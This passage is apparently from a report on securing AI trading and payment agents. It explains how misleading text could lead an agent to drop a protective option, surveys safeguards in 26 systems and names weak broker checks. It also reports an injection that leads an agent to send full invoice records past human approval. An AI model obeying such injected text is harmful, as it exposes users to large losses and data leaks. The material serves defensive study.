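In their example, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. It receives $1 per share more for the first than it pays for the second. If the share price falls below $95, the agent has to buy shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. The most it can lose per contract is

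(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the put it was going to buy, it has no guaranteed price at which to sell. The shares could become worthless, so the most it can lose is

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

The second calculation keeps the $1 payment the same for simplicity. In practice, the agent would also save the price of the second put, so the maximum loss would be slightly lower. On the simplified figures, the two trades turn out as follows:

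| Share price when the options expire | With the bought put | Without the bought put |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The bought put makes no difference unless the share price falls below $95. Text could therefore lead an agent to drop it by accurately describing it as an expense that rarely pays off. The agent would still be betting that the share price will hold up, so a test that checks only for a change from buying to selling would miss the attack.

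A deterministic engine would calculate the maximum loss correctly for both trades. The calculation protects the account only if software compares the loss with a limit before the order is placed and can refuse the order. This check can work even when nobody detects the misleading text, because the software can calculate the maximum loss from the order itself.

Some option positions have no maximum loss. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares or holding another option as protection may have to buy them at the market price, however high.

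### Safeguards in 26 options-trading systems

To find out how many systems have such checks, Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, brokers' documentation and research papers. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects, of which 215 were eligible. They chose 26 systems from all these sources to score: all 8 broker interfaces for AI agents that they found, both eligible academic systems, all 7 eligible open-source projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and 9 less popular projects that added variety.

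Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard received full marks only if code, configuration or the platform's rules enforced it outside the model. An instruction in the prompt counted as partial, because the model reads it alongside text an attacker may have written. Any check that the agent could clear by itself also counted as partial.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
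| Can trade without mandatory human approval | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Authenticate their text sources | 0 of 26 |
| Check market data against an independent source | 0 of 26 |

The brokers' interfaces were among the most exposed, with 6 of the 8 able to reach an unlimited loss. Some had safeguards, but these did little to restrain an agent. Tastytrade requires a trial run before an order, but the same agent can request the trial run and submit the order. Webull's software includes limits on order size, but the code that checks options orders never uses them. A hackathon project with no stars was one of the best-protected systems, with eight safeguards enforced outside the model.

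The researchers chose nine of the systems for variety, so the overall counts don't estimate how common these weaknesses are. Eleven of the other 17 systems could reach an unlimited loss. The scores are based on public documentation and code, and a broker may have protections it doesn't publish. One person did the original scoring, and a language model helped score 13 systems added later. The study reports no measure of agreement between scorers.

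Wang and Saxena didn't attack any of the systems, and they found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. Their study is good evidence that many systems lack a documented final safeguard, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

### Loss limits and approved payees

Limiting the size of an order is different from limiting its possible loss. A rule that allows one contract at a time would accept the example trade with or without the bought put. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss already had a size limit. A loss limit of $500 would accept the trade with the put, which risks $400, and reject it without the put, when it risks $9,900. Steward's invariant core used a similar idea for shares, though its calculation assumed the system could sell at a preset price.

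If the broker handles the two puts separately and only the sale goes through, the agent briefly holds the unprotected position. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend calculating the maximum loss for each part of an order as well as for the whole. A per-order limit also needs to be combined with a daily or account-wide limit, because 25 trades that each risk $400 can lose $10,000 together.

A broker can instead ban uncovered options, which are sold without shares, cash or another option to back them. Alpaca does this, and Robinhood's documented order tool doesn't offer uncovered options either. The ban rules out unlimited losses, but an agent may still be able to sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. With a strike of $100 and a $1 payment, the maximum loss is again $9,900. The cash requirement keeps the customer from owing money they don't have, but it doesn't reduce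 the possible loss.

Loss limits also allow unwise trades if the possible loss is small enough. For example, an agent may correctly expect a share to rise but buy an option that expires before the rise. The most it can lose is the price of the option, which may be within the limit, but a manipulated agent could make that mistake repeatedly.

Payments need different checks because the whole amount can go to the wrong person. The European Financial Services Round Table's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) draws on workshops with security specialists from European banks and insurers. It recommends that ordinary software check amounts and approved payees before a tool call goes ahead, and that firms not rely on a language model's reasoning alone.

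In one of EFR's examples, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent into using its refund tool to make a large transfer to an outside account. The proposed software blocks any refund that changes the recipient's account number or exceeds a set amount. It also records every attempt and raises an alert.

These rules would stop the transfer in the example regardless of what text led the agent to attempt it. They are less useful when a false amount falls below the threshold, or when an injection causes a second payment to an approved company, as in Dongol's analysis. A payee list would not help with the options trade either, because the danger is in the terms of the contract.

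### What a person can check before approving

Human approval can catch problems that fixed rules miss, but only if the person sees the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that an approved-recipient list would not catch. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless.

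The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests involving email, documents or purchasing.

| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
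| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but people using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The last screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range included zero.

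Bank customers might do better than the volunteers because they would be protecting their own money, whereas the volunteers had nothing at stake. They might do worse because half of the requests in the test were unsafe, and customers who rarely meet an attack may check less carefully. The last two screens also at least doubled the time people spent on each decision compared with the short description, which would be hard to sustain if an assistant asked often.

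Customers can reasonably check a payee's name or notice an unexpectedly large payment, but they can't see an instruction hidden in a document, and few could tell whether an option's price reflects a sensible estimate of future volatility. In Wang and Saxena's study, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation required customers to approve every order, yet an unlimited loss was still possible on both. A customer who approves the example trade without its protective put may see only a routine order that brings in money.

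Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate the maximum loss and show it when asking for approval. The customer would then compare $400 with $9,900 instead of working out the effect of a missing put. They also recommend asking through a channel the agent doesn't control, and tying the approval to the exact order so the agent can't change the order afterwards.

Software can also stop some requests before a person sees them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks which files an agent used to make another file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 rule violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, one agent's rate of forbidden outcomes fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work. These figures can't be compared directly with the volunteers' results, but they are a good reason not to leave the whole decision to a customer.

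EFR also combines automatic rules with human approval. In its example of an agent that manages a client's investments, software blocks trades in types of asset the client hasn't authorised. It holds authorised trades above a certain level of risk until a member of an investment committee has reviewed them. This division makes sense because software can apply a client's restrictions consistently, while a specialist is better placed than most customers to judge an unusual trade. But EFR gives no evidence of how often reviewers would catch a bad trade. Its recommendations are also not binding on the firms that contributed to them.
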